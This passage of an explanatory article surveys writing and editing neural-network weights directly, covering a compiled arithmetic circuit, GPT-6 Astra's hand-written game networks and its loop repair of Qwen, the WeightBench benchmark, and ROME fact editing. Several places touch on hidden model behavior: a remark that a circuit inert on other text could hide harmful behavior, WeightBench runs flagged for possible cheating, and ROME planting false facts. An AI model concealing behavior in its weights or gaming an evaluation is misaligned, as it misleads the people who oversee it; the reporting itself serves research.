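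The last two rows differ because the language model sometimes adds to a correct answer. For "10+ -8=", the circuit in one version of Qwen wrote 2 and switched off, and the language model then added a 0. This happened mostly with bare equations. In 50 tests with an equation in the middle of a sentence, Granite gave the answer and continued correctly in 98%, and Qwen did so in all of them.

For comparison, Sah trained both models on 12,800 arithmetic examples with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the original weights without changing them. Granite then scored 42.2% and Qwen 61.7%. Unmodified Qwen scored 73.7% in the same comparison, so training made it worse, and the result is only weak evidence that writing weights beats training. The unmodified scores also differ from those in the main test, which suggests that the two tests used different problems or scoring. A short Python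 program that finds equations and solves them scored 100% without any change to the weights. Sah's argument for the circuit is that some systems can't run outside code and that the circuit doesn't interrupt text generation.

An early version of the Granite circuit calculated correctly but made the model much worse at reasoning. Granite's tokenizer groups digits, so 1245 normally becomes the two tokens "1" and "245". The early circuit wrote each digit as a separate token, which Granite had rarely seen in training. In one problem, the model went on to write "1.2.4.5 / 15". The model solved 22 of 60 grade-school word problems, down from 41, although the circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems lost. Unmodified Granite made the same kind of mistake when Sah gave it numbers split into single digits. The final version fixed this by writing standard tokens, and it solved 42 of the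 60 problems. The early circuit had met its specification, which covered which digits to write but not how the rest of the model would use them.

The circuit is also supposed to do nothing on other text. Sah tested this on 10,400 prompts, about half from real sources such as news articles, medical abstracts and code, and the rest near misses such as decimals, dates, chains of operations and numbers that were too long. The circuit never activated, and its contribution to the output scores was exactly zero. An "off" signal pushes its gates to around −300, where SiLU is so close to 0 that the computer rounds it to 0. Faster approximate arithmetic can break this rounding, so Sah lists such arithmetic as unsupported. Sah also points out that a circuit with no effect on other text would be useful to someone hiding harmful behavior.

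Even with the circuit off, the wider model isn't identical to the original, because the added entries slightly change normalization and rounding. The first 48 tokens of output matched the original model's on 40 of 80 open-ended prompts for Granite and 62 of 80 for Qwen. Benchmark accuracy changed little over 4,392 reasoning questions, going from 56.5% to 56.9% in Granite and from 66.1% to 66.4% in Qwen. Both models stayed within all the limits on acceptable losses that Sah had set before running these tests. In a small safety test, both still refused all 40 harmful requests.

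### What the proof covers

To multiply, the circuit adds up columns of digit products and calculates how much to carry. A column that adds up to 29 carries 2, and one that adds up to 30 carries 3, so the threshold between them is 29.5. The circuit stores each sum only approximately, but the carry is correct as long as the error stays below 0.5. Sah proved that the error never exceeds a limit that grows in proportion to the sum.

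In FP32, the standard 32-bit format, the error is below 0.15 even for a sum of 81, the largest the proof needs to cover, so every carry is exact. BF16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 64 and 128 it can represent only multiples of one half. Its worst-case error reaches 1.43 at 81 and exceeds 0.5 for all sums above 28. For those sums, the proof no longer applies, and the only evidence that the carries are correct comes from tests.

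In those tests, Granite made carry errors in about 1% of products when run in BF16. For example, it gave −348 × 29 as −9,082 instead of −10,092. In FP32, it got all the same problems right. Qwen made no such errors in 400 multiplications, probably because its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, which the circuit can store in binary.

Sah also simulated a circuit that divides six-digit numbers and depends even more on precision. The table includes TF32, a format of intermediate precision that some graphics processors use.

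| Format | Largest possible error for a sum of 81 | Correct results in 10,000 simulated divisions |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.15 | 100% |
| TF32 | 0.31 | 73.9% |
| BF16 | 1.43 | 56.1% |

The circuit is small enough to run in FP32 while the language model stays in BF16 or a coarser format. Running the circuit in FP32 restored the proof for carries and fixed the Granite multiplications that had failed.

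The proof covers the circuit's components, but not every step from prompt to answer. For example, how reliably the circuit recognizes an equation is known only from tests. Granite's tokenizer turns the "+-" in "888+-25=" into one token, and the circuit then stays off. Problems at the very start of a text can also lead to wrong answers if no special start token precedes them, because the first token then has an unusually large vector. Granite got only 23 of 32 such problems right, even in FP32. On 3,000 problems in eight formats, including some chosen to be difficult, Granite's accuracy was 94.1% and Qwen's was 96.6%.

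Sah compiled a second circuit with few enough possible inputs to test them all. It evaluates logical formulas containing three True or False values, such as "True AND NOT False OR True". Both models correctly evaluated all 576 formulas of this form in three prompt formats. The models could still get the same formulas wrong when different text precedes them.

### Other ways to add a module

In Sah's models, a written rule in the weights determines when the circuit runs. Other designs leave this to outside software or to training.

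In *Mastering Symbolic Operations*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) placed compiled networks for tasks such as addition and reversing text beside a pretrained language model. Either the language model or a compiled network writes each token. A compiled network gives its answer a score of 1, while the language model's scores are always below 1, so the system uses the compiled network's answer whenever a switch turns that network on. If the language model gets 364425 − 216582 wrong, the subtraction network can supply the correct answer, 147843.

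The compiled networks carry out their programs exactly, but the programs may be wrong. For some tasks, Weng and colleagues had a language model write 20 candidate programs and kept those that gave the right answers on a set of examples. Passing this test doesn't prove that a program works on other inputs.

Accounts of the switch differ. Sah says gradient descent joins the modules to the language model, whereas Weng and colleagues describe a predefined switch that works without further preparation. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) also describe the routing as handcrafted rules and question whether this has any advantage over running ordinary code outside the model.

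Their own method trains the algorithm into the language model's existing weights. They compiled three programs with Tracr and trained GPT-2-large, an older language model, to reproduce the variables of each compiled network in part of its residual stream. The training also rewarded correct answers and penalized changes in the model's behavior on ordinary text. Adding noise to this part of the stream did much more damage than adding noise elsewhere, so the model uses the variables.

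The compiled program is exact, but the language model only learns to imitate it. The model got 95.0% of additions right, compared with 99.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. On sums with four-digit numbers, which were outside its training data, it got only 0.9% right. It did better at checking whether brackets balance, scoring 98.5% on inputs three times as long as those in training, compared with 88.6% for fine-tuning. The design has no separate switch for the algorithm, so training also determines when the model uses it, and nothing guarantees that the model will do so on unfamiliar inputs.

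A single decision can also combine compiled and trained parts. In *Compiling to linear neurons*, Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025) describe Cajal, a small programming language for building such combinations. One of their programs leaves an image unchanged if it shows the digit 1 and otherwise turns it into a 1. The "if" is compiled, but a trained network judges whether the image shows a 1. They proved that the compiler translates programs correctly, which is stronger evidence than the tests that support Tracr. But if the trained network misjudges the image, the correctly compiled "if" still picks the wrong branch.

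The company Percepta avoided the question of when to run a module by building a transformer that only runs programs. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes turning C code into tokens, which the transformer then executes for millions of steps. According to *The Internalization of Computation*, the program interpreter is compiled into a network with 7 layers, 18 attention heads and 36 numbers per token.

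The difficult part is retrieving a stored value quickly from a very long text. According to austegard.com's *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, Percepta does this by placing memory addresses on a parabola. If address a has the key (2a, −a²) and a request for address b has the query (b, 1), the score is b² − (a − b)², which is highest when a equals b. The curve's shape lets the transformer find the highest score without checking every earlier token. The interpreter is written rather than learned, but it isn't a general language model, so a person or another model must supply a correct program.

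Related projects add processors to language models that can also hold a conversation. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes Qwenputer, which adds a 32-bit processor to Qwen3.5-4B as extra layers, and QwenPU, which extends that processor. QwenPU is flexible enough to run a very small story-writing model as a program, but it is slow because the host model has to process about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story.

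Chawla and Dhiman compile a story generator into the layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, so that each character takes only one token. They avoid rounding errors by limiting the generator's weights during training. Each of the generator's hidden neurons adds up whole numbers and outputs 1 if the total z reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU units can compute this exactly as ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ). BF16 can represent every whole number from −256 to 256, and the weight limits keep the calculation within that range.

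The resulting layers reproduced the trained generator's output exactly in tests of 300 characters. The copying is exact, but the storytelling is not, because the generator learned it from examples. Its stories become inconsistent about who is in them within a few sentences, and it predicts text less well than the model that QwenPU runs (1.145 bits per character against 0.894, where lower is better). Compiling the generator also brings the combined model to 18.1 GB, which is very large for a host with only 0.8 billion weights.

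The decision to run the generator relies on what the host learned in training. The host is prompted to say whether the user wants a story, and an outside program starts the generator if "yes" scores higher than "no". In a test of 60 messages, the host recognized all 30 story requests but also mistook 4 of the other 30 messages for story requests. These were a request for a haiku, a request for a limerick, a message about the Eiffel Tower's past, and a question about a story the user already knew. With the larger Qwen3.5-4B as host, the system sorted all 60 correctly.

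## Networks written and repaired by GPT-6 Astra

Tracr and Sah's calculator both depend on a person to design the computation, even where software fills in the weights. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that GPT-6 Astra could also design the computation. Given the rules of a video game, Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays it. Astra also repaired a language model that kept getting stuck. They call this weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose language model reads, writes or edits another network's weights by reasoning about what those weights compute, without gradient descent.

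Astra wrote and repaired networks in two quite different ways. For the video games, it had no tools and returned every weight in a single reply. For the language model, it wrote Python code to analyze the weights and tested its changes on practice problems. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, argues that these are separate techniques, so success with one is little evidence of success with the other.

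### A Breakout network written in one reply

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball bouncing up into a wall of bricks. Takehi and colleagues used a miniature version from a collection called MinAtar, with a board of 10 × 10 cells. The network has 600 inputs, from six grids of zeros and ones that mark where different kinds of object are. These feed into two layers of 32 units, followed by six outputs, one per action. The network has 20,486 weights, including biases.

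Astra received the rules and the game's source code but couldn't run anything or see a score. Only 815 of the weights are nonzero, and the network uses only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer. Two of these detect which way the ball is moving. The other four compute the column where it will land, allowing for bounces off the side walls. The second layer moves the paddle toward that column. The units that make the decision have weights between 200 and 1,000, so they are always fully on or fully off. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks, but the ball still breaks them as long as the paddle keeps returning it.

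Over 1,000 games, this network averaged 517 points. Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, and the resulting networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra might have remembered a Breakout network from its training data, so they also asked it for networks for two variants of their own, a mirror image of the game and an inverted version with the paddle at the top. These networks averaged 515 on both variants. A network for the standard game scored 0.5 on the mirrored version and 0.0 on the inverted one, so Astra was apparently working from the code in its prompt.

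Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, can also write such networks. Two of its three networks for the mirrored game scored about 450. But in five of nine runs it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote no weights.

### The trained network that Astra beat

For comparison, Takehi and colleagues trained networks with the same layout using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The network plays the game, and gradient descent raises the probability of moves that led to more points. After 500 million steps of play, the best network scored 25.

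Astra's network beat the trained one twentyfold, but the trained network was probably a poor one. Goworek and colleagues point to a 2024 study in which a tuned version of PPO reached 679 points on MinAtar Breakout. The set-ups may differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. On two other MinAtar games, Astra's network didn't beat even the weak baseline, scoring 53 against 55 on Asterix and 53 against 89 on Seaquest. In the replication, its networks averaged 66 on Asterix but only 26 on Seaquest.

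The MIT experiments also lack a comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code, which Maier (2026) mentions in *Weight-Space Programming*. Goworek and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving several models the same prompt but asking for a Python program instead of weights.

| Model | Released | Breakout score of its Python program | Breakout score of its networks |
|---|---|---|---|
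| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 79 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 |

(The average for Opus 5.5 counts two unfinished runs as 0. Its one finished network scored 336.)

Every model did better at writing Python programs than at writing network weights. In July 2026, Opus 5 could already write an excellent program, but its network was poor, so it didn't lack a strategy. Astra's new ability is translating a strategy into weights.

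### Turning the network back into a program

If Astra's network is a translated program, someone should be able to translate it back. Goworek and colleagues separately gave Astra and Opus 5.5 the network's weights and the game's source code and asked each to write an equivalent Python program. The models could analyze the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or the game. Astra took about four minutes and Opus 5.5 about six.

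Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games they averaged 502.9 points, the same as the network. Both models also described the plan Astra had set out when it wrote the network. Neither model was specially trained for this, unlike Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler for Tracr's networks.

The agreement on 49,189 states is still a test result, but the large weights make it strong evidence that the Python versions match the network. These weights keep Astra's decision units fully on or off, so the match holds even on boards that could never occur in a game. Opus 5.5 used weights of only ±3 for the same purpose in its own network, and the Python version of that network is exact only for boards that can occur.

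Goworek and colleagues also had the two models decompile weak networks that scored 14 and 1. The resulting programs matched the networks in every state tested, including their mistakes, so a faithful translation can still describe a bad strategy. Decompiling is useful for safety because a person can read the plan and find the mistakes before anyone uses the network. This works because the network is sparse and its plan is explicit, neither of which is true of ordinary trained networks.

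Astra also wrote a much larger network, with 1.5 million weights, that plays Go on a 9 × 9 board. It again started from rules, about things like which groups of stones are about to be captured, and turned them into weights, this time with the help of Python. When Astra wrote the network without ever running it, the network won 26% to 43% of its games against a trained network of the same size. When Astra could use 50 forward passes (each runs the network on a batch of inputs) to test and revise its work, the network won 70% to 79%. Maier points out that the MIT researchers trained all the opponents themselves, so these results don't show how Astra's network would do against an established Go program.

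### Handwritten digits, which have no program

A few rules are enough to play Breakout well, but most tasks that people train networks for have no such rules. Goworek and colleagues therefore asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. As with the games, Astra had one reply, no tools, and no access to the images. The network again had two hidden layers of 32 units.

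| Method | Accuracy on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Weights written by Astra (average of three networks) | 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Training a network with the same layout on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra used the same design each time. The first layer measures the ink in particular regions, strokes and loops, and the second compares these measurements with several imagined ways of drawing each digit. The networks recognized 74% to 86% of the 0s and 1s but only 17% to 23% of the 9s. Astra wasn't recalling a known network here either, because its networks for digits rotated a quarter turn did just as well, averaging 49.4%.

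The averaged images are a cruder method than Astra's design, but they come from real handwriting. Nobody knows precisely enough how far a typical 9 leans, or how often people leave its loop open, to put that into weights from memory. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, ran a looser version of the test. Claude Fable 5.2 had to set the 5,994 weights of a digit classifier without fitting them to data, but after each attempt it saw the classifier's accuracy and which digits the classifier had confused. The result resembled the hand-crafted methods of image recognition that deep learning replaced.

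This limits what written weights could do for AI safety. Someone could write a rule like "Never approve a payment above $1,000 without a signature" into weights. "Don't mislead the user" is more like digit recognition, since people can often recognize a violation but can't list the conditions that make it one. Weights written for such a behavior can only approximate it, and Astra's approximation of digit recognition was wrong half the time. Goworek and colleagues tested only one task of this kind, and Astra might have done much better if it had seen the images. But then part of the behavior would have come from examples, and the writer could no longer say exactly what the network was supposed to do.

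### Games that nobody had published

Good strategies for Breakout and Go are well known, so *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) tested whether models can write networks for unfamiliar tasks, using 20 families of unpublished puzzle games. Nine language models read each game's source code and produced a player for it. The players then faced levels and visual styles that the models hadn't seen.

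The four strongest models, including Astra, wrote Python players that solved 97% to 100% of the new levels. When the models had to set the 57,289 weights of a network with a fixed layout, with up to three rounds of feedback, their networks solved 33% to 56%. When they could also choose the layout, their networks solved 68% to 90%. Lehmann describes these last networks as programs in network form. Of their weights, 93% are exactly zero, and 90% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two.

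The written networks' one clear advantage over trained ones was in handling unfamiliar levels and visual styles. When Lehmann trained the fixed network on the levels the language models had been able to study, it solved at most 11% of the new ones. A new visual style alone lowered the trained networks' scores by 34 to 79 percentage points, even on levels they had practiced, but lowered the written networks' scores by at most 8. The comparison is uneven because the language models read the rules, while training used only examples. But being able to start from the rules is the main reason to write weights directly, and these results show that it can help a network handle situations its examples don't cover.

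Using written networks as a starting point for training failed in Lehmann's tests. The first PPO update removed most of a written network's success, and random noise of the same size did the same damage. Two of three models could write weights that withstood about 10,000 times as much noise, but the first PPO update on those weights was also 10 to 100 times larger and still ruined them. Switching part of the calculation from FP32 to TF32, a coarser number format, changed the decisions of 11 of the 60 written networks tested.

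### Finding the direction of a loop

Astra can also repair networks that someone else has trained. One network drove a simulated car that had to back up before jumping over a strip, and the car had failed in all 256 attempts. Astra read the weights and a recording of one failure, then changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

The best-known repair concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. In its thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering, it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers in this mode hit the 32,768-token limit.

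Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at math. They gave it Python and the weights, and allowed it 50 forward passes, each of which could cover hundreds of practice problems. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) points out that the prompt already mentioned looping as a possible problem. The prompt didn't say how to fix it. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the work took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service outage to end.

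Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the method from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, where one text in each pair contains reasoning that makes progress and the other contains a version of it that goes in circles. It ran all eight texts through Qwen and recorded the residual stream at one layer. It subtracted the average vector for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones and scaled the difference to length 1 to get u, the direction in which the residual stream moves when the model loops.

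### Subtracting the direction from the weights

Astra then edited two of Qwen's MLP layers, numbers 15 and 19, so that they would push the residual stream away from u. Each MLP layer ends with a matrix W. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations of the layer's 3,584 neurons, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the columns of W, the layer adds this vector to the residual stream:

Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …

Each column is therefore the fixed output vector of one neuron.

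A column w has a part that points along u and a part that doesn't. Because u has length 1, the part along u is (u·w)u, where u·w is the dot product. The remainder, r = w − (u·w)u, is perpendicular to u. Astra's edit subtracts a multiple a of the part along u:

w → w − a(u·w)u = (1 − a)(u·w)u + r

The remainder r does not depend on a. If a is 1, the part along u disappears, so the neuron no longer pushes toward looping. If a is 6, the part along u is multiplied by −5, so a neuron that pushed toward looping now pushes away from it five times as hard. For example, in two dimensions, u = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (2, 1) give u·w = 2 and r = (0.8, −0.6).

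| a | Edited column | Amount along u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| 6 | (−5.2, −8.6) | −10 |

The edit is rank-one because every column changes by a multiple of the same vector. Column j changes by vⱼu, where vⱼ is −a(u·wⱼ), or 0 if Astra left that column alone, so the change to the whole matrix is the column vector u times the row vector v. At each token, the edited layer adds an extra (v·h)u to the residual stream. The size of this addition depends on which neurons are active, but it always lies along u. Later layers then process the changed vector, so the effect on the model's text is less limited.

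Astra chose a and the columns by trying different versions on practice problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, a = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, a = 2 | 43% |
| Every column, a = 3 | 48% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, a = 6 | 55% |

In each layer, the final version edits the 64 columns that wrote the most along u in looping text. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

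### What the repair did and didn't improve

With the final edit, accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Takehi and colleagues also ran the experiment with lower limits on the number of forward passes. The table also includes IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Forward passes allowed | MATH-500 accuracy | IFEval accuracy | MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit |
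|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 49.0% | 87.2% |
| 25 | 14.1% | 39.9% | 86.4% |
| 50 | 48.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

Math accuracy rose sharply only when the loops stopped. Takehi and colleagues say the repair "lets the model finish answers it could already work out" and doesn't make it better at math. They also tried the experiment on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, and Astra reported that an improvement was "not established".

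Astra's edit with a budget of 25 forward passes followed instructions less well than its edit with 10. The MIT researchers ran each budget only once, so a second attempt with 50 passes might turn out much better or much worse. A third of the answers still hit the limit after the repair, and nobody has proved that the edit prevents loops on any stated set of inputs.

### Other ways to stop the loops

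Most of the gain is possible without changing any weights. Qwen's makers warn that this model tends to loop in thinking mode, and they leave the mode off by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes a test of the unedited model with thinking off and the recommended settings. The model scored between 44.0% and 51.7% at the same token limit, depending on how one counts the answers, and only 6 of about 2,000 answers hit the limit. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the score fell to 30.0%.

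In another replication, by Jonathan Coletti, the edited model scored 50.2% with thinking on, but with thinking off the edit lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 43.6%. Takehi and colleagues correctly reply that turning thinking off doesn't repair the weights, but someone who only wants correct answers can get nearly all the benefit that way. The small loss with thinking off also illustrates the usual risk of editing a trained network, since the model uses the same columns when it isn't looping.

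Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent researcher would have made the same repair, because people already remove refusals from open models by finding a direction and subtracting it. ZhiW classifies the edit as a form of activation steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. The extra term (v·h)u adds such a vector, with a strength that depends on the activations. ZhiW also credits Astra with a good decision in building the direction from short texts it invented, which worked substantially better than using Qwen's real output.

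Astra took about 15 minutes to find u and about 8 hours to choose the columns and amounts. Barry shows that a standard algorithm can do the second step in minutes. The push along u at each token is v·h, which is linear in v. One can therefore require v·h to be at most some negative number −δ at tokens inside a loop, and between −ε and ε at tokens of productive reasoning. Finding the v that meets these conditions with the smallest total size, |v₁| + |v₂| + …, is a linear program, which general solvers can solve efficiently. Minimizing this total also tends to set most entries of v to exactly zero, so the algorithm chooses the columns as well as the amounts. In practice no v met every condition, so Barry penalized violations instead of forbidding them.

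| Edit | Weights changed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 68.2% | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program with Astra's u | 16,291 | 69.6% | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program with an automatically chosen u | 16,271 | 65.4% | 47.8% | 60.4% |

The linear program did about as well while changing one-eighth as many weights. In the last row, simple software picked out the looping text and computed u from it without a language model. Both versions still edited the two layers that Astra picked.

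*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) compares Astra's edit with gradient descent. Syed selected between 140 and 139,750 of Qwen's weights and trained only those, using the model's own correct answers to other problems. Training took 2 to 9 minutes on one graphics processor. At the full limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and the trained edit about 46%. At 4,096 tokens, the trained edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of the trained one gave 62.2% at the full limit and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. Although training destroyed the game networks that models had written from nothing, a small trained change worked well alongside Astra's edit to a language model.

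These comparisons also bear on whether Astra understood the weights it changed. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that a model may find a successful edit by search rather than understanding. In Ahmed's tests, Opus 5.5 interpreted the weights of small image classifiers partly by accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers and partly by guessing that the training data was a familiar dataset. It mistook a classifier of satellite photographs for one trained on pictures of animals. In the Qwen repair, the random-direction control supports Astra's explanation of the fault, but Astra found the columns and the size of the edit by trial and error.

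### WeightBench

Individual demonstrations don't show how reliable models are at this kind of work. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, assembled 42 tasks on networks ranging from about 2,000 weights to 7 billion. The models work in a closed environment that limits forward passes and watches for hidden ones, so that they can't simply try edits until one works. Each task gets a score between 0 and 1:

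score = G × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1s) × (1 − 0.1c)

G is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved, and D is the drop in the edited network's score on unrelated tests. The terms s and c are the shares of the allowed edit size and computation that the model used. Suppose an edit achieves 60% of the possible improvement, lowers the score on unrelated tests by 10 percentage points, and uses all of the allowed edit size and half of the allowed computation. It scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.41. Because the terms are multiplied, even a tiny edit scores 0 if it achieves no improvement.

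| Kind of task (number of tasks) | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights (10) | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Writing networks from nothing (6) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Repairing networks (13) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Recognizing impossible edits (5) | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Compressing networks without data (8) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Marasini and colleagues did not test Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol skipped four repair tasks that involve reasoning loops, so its repair score covers only nine tasks. Runs that the environment flagged for possible cheating count as 0 until a person reviews them, and nobody has reviewed them yet. The environment flagged 11 of the 77 runs by Opus 5.5, so the true scores may be higher.

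The best models are good at writing small networks and reading weights, which fits the Breakout results, but they are much worse at changing language models. No model's repair of a language model came close to one fitted with gradients. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because for half of the 42 tasks the reference solution uses information the models don't get, such as gradients computed on sample prompts. Such a solution shows that a good edit exists, but not that anyone could find it by studying the weights.

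The tasks on impossible edits test whether a model makes an edit when it can work and declines when it can't. A small edit can sometimes remove an obstacle, as with Qwen's loops, but it can't supply a skill the network never learned, as with Gemma. The three Claude models that Marasini and colleagues tested scored about 0.5 on these tasks, roughly what guessing would give, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored lower. Users therefore can't rely on a current model to decline when a safety repair is impossible.

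## Changing one stored fact: ROME and its successors

Astra's repair of Qwen changed a habit that appeared in all kinds of text. Most research on model editing has the narrower aim of changing one fact that a language model has learned, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, without changing anything else. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Like Astra's repair, ROME adds a rank-one change to the last matrix of an MLP layer, but it calculates the change with a formula instead of finding it by trial and error.

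### An MLP matrix as a store of facts

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares an MLP layer to a lookup. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the text (the key), and its output vector carries information about which tokens tend to follow that pattern (the value).

ROME varies this view by treating the activations of all the layer's neurons together as one key k, and the layer's last matrix W as the store. The product Wk is the value v, which the layer adds to the residual stream. If k represents "Space Needle", v should carry the model's information about the Space Needle, including that it is in Seattle. If the keys have n dimensions, a matrix can store n arbitrary key-value pairs exactly. It can generally store more than n only approximately.

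Meng and colleagues ran each prompt three times to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. In the first run, the model completed a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and they recorded its internal vectors. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its recorded value. If the model then gave the right answer, that vector carried the relevant information.

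Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts as they process the end of the subject's name.

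A successful edit at such a layer doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. Meng and colleagues suspect that any middle layer could hold any fact equally well, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes surprising differences between where causal methods locate facts and where editing works.

### Deriving the ROME update

ROME first computes a key and a value. For the key, it averages the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random openings. For the value, it uses gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model predict the new answer when that vector replaces the layer's output. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". The search adjusts only the value vector, and ROME then calculates the new weights algebraically.

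Let the columns of K be the keys already in the store and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that training left W with the smallest possible squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ.

The new matrix W′ should also have the smallest possible error, but it must send k exactly to v. This constraint adds a term with an unknown column vector L, called a Lagrange multiplier:

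W′C = VKᵀ + Lkᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Lkᵀ. Since C is symmetric,

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

Requiring that W′k = v then fixes L:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Nobody has a list of the keys that a model really stores, so ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text.

The edit adds the correction v − Wk to the output for the edited key k. For any other input x, it adds the same correction multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀx / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. For example, suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, k is (1, 0) and v is (0, 1). The correction is then (−1, 1), and the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

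| Input | Output before | Share of the correction | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0, 1.4) |

The edit produces exactly the intended output for its key and preserves the output for the perpendicular input, but it also unintentionally changes the output for the third input. In a language model, that third input might be the key for another landmark.

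The matrix C shifts this spillover from common keys to rare ones. Suppose the stored keys lie mostly along (0.6, 0.8), so that C is ten times as large in that direction as in the perpendicular one. The share for (0.6, 0.8) falls from 0.6 to 0.09, but (0, 1), which the first version left unchanged, now gets a share of −0.64 and moves to (0.64, 0.36).

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. An edit counts as successful if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The table's last column shows how often the model kept its original answer for similar subjects.

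| GPT-2 XL | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

In one example, ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model then described him as working with a fellow physician, and the edit didn't change the physicist Robert Millikan's field. But the model also falsely credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine, which wasn't part of the edit. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing the answer to "Where is the Space Needle?" doesn't change the answer to "What is Seattle's iconic landmark?", which needs its own edit.

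### From one fact to thousands

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to many facts at once with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and those of R are the corrections they need, MEMIT changes the matrix by

RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

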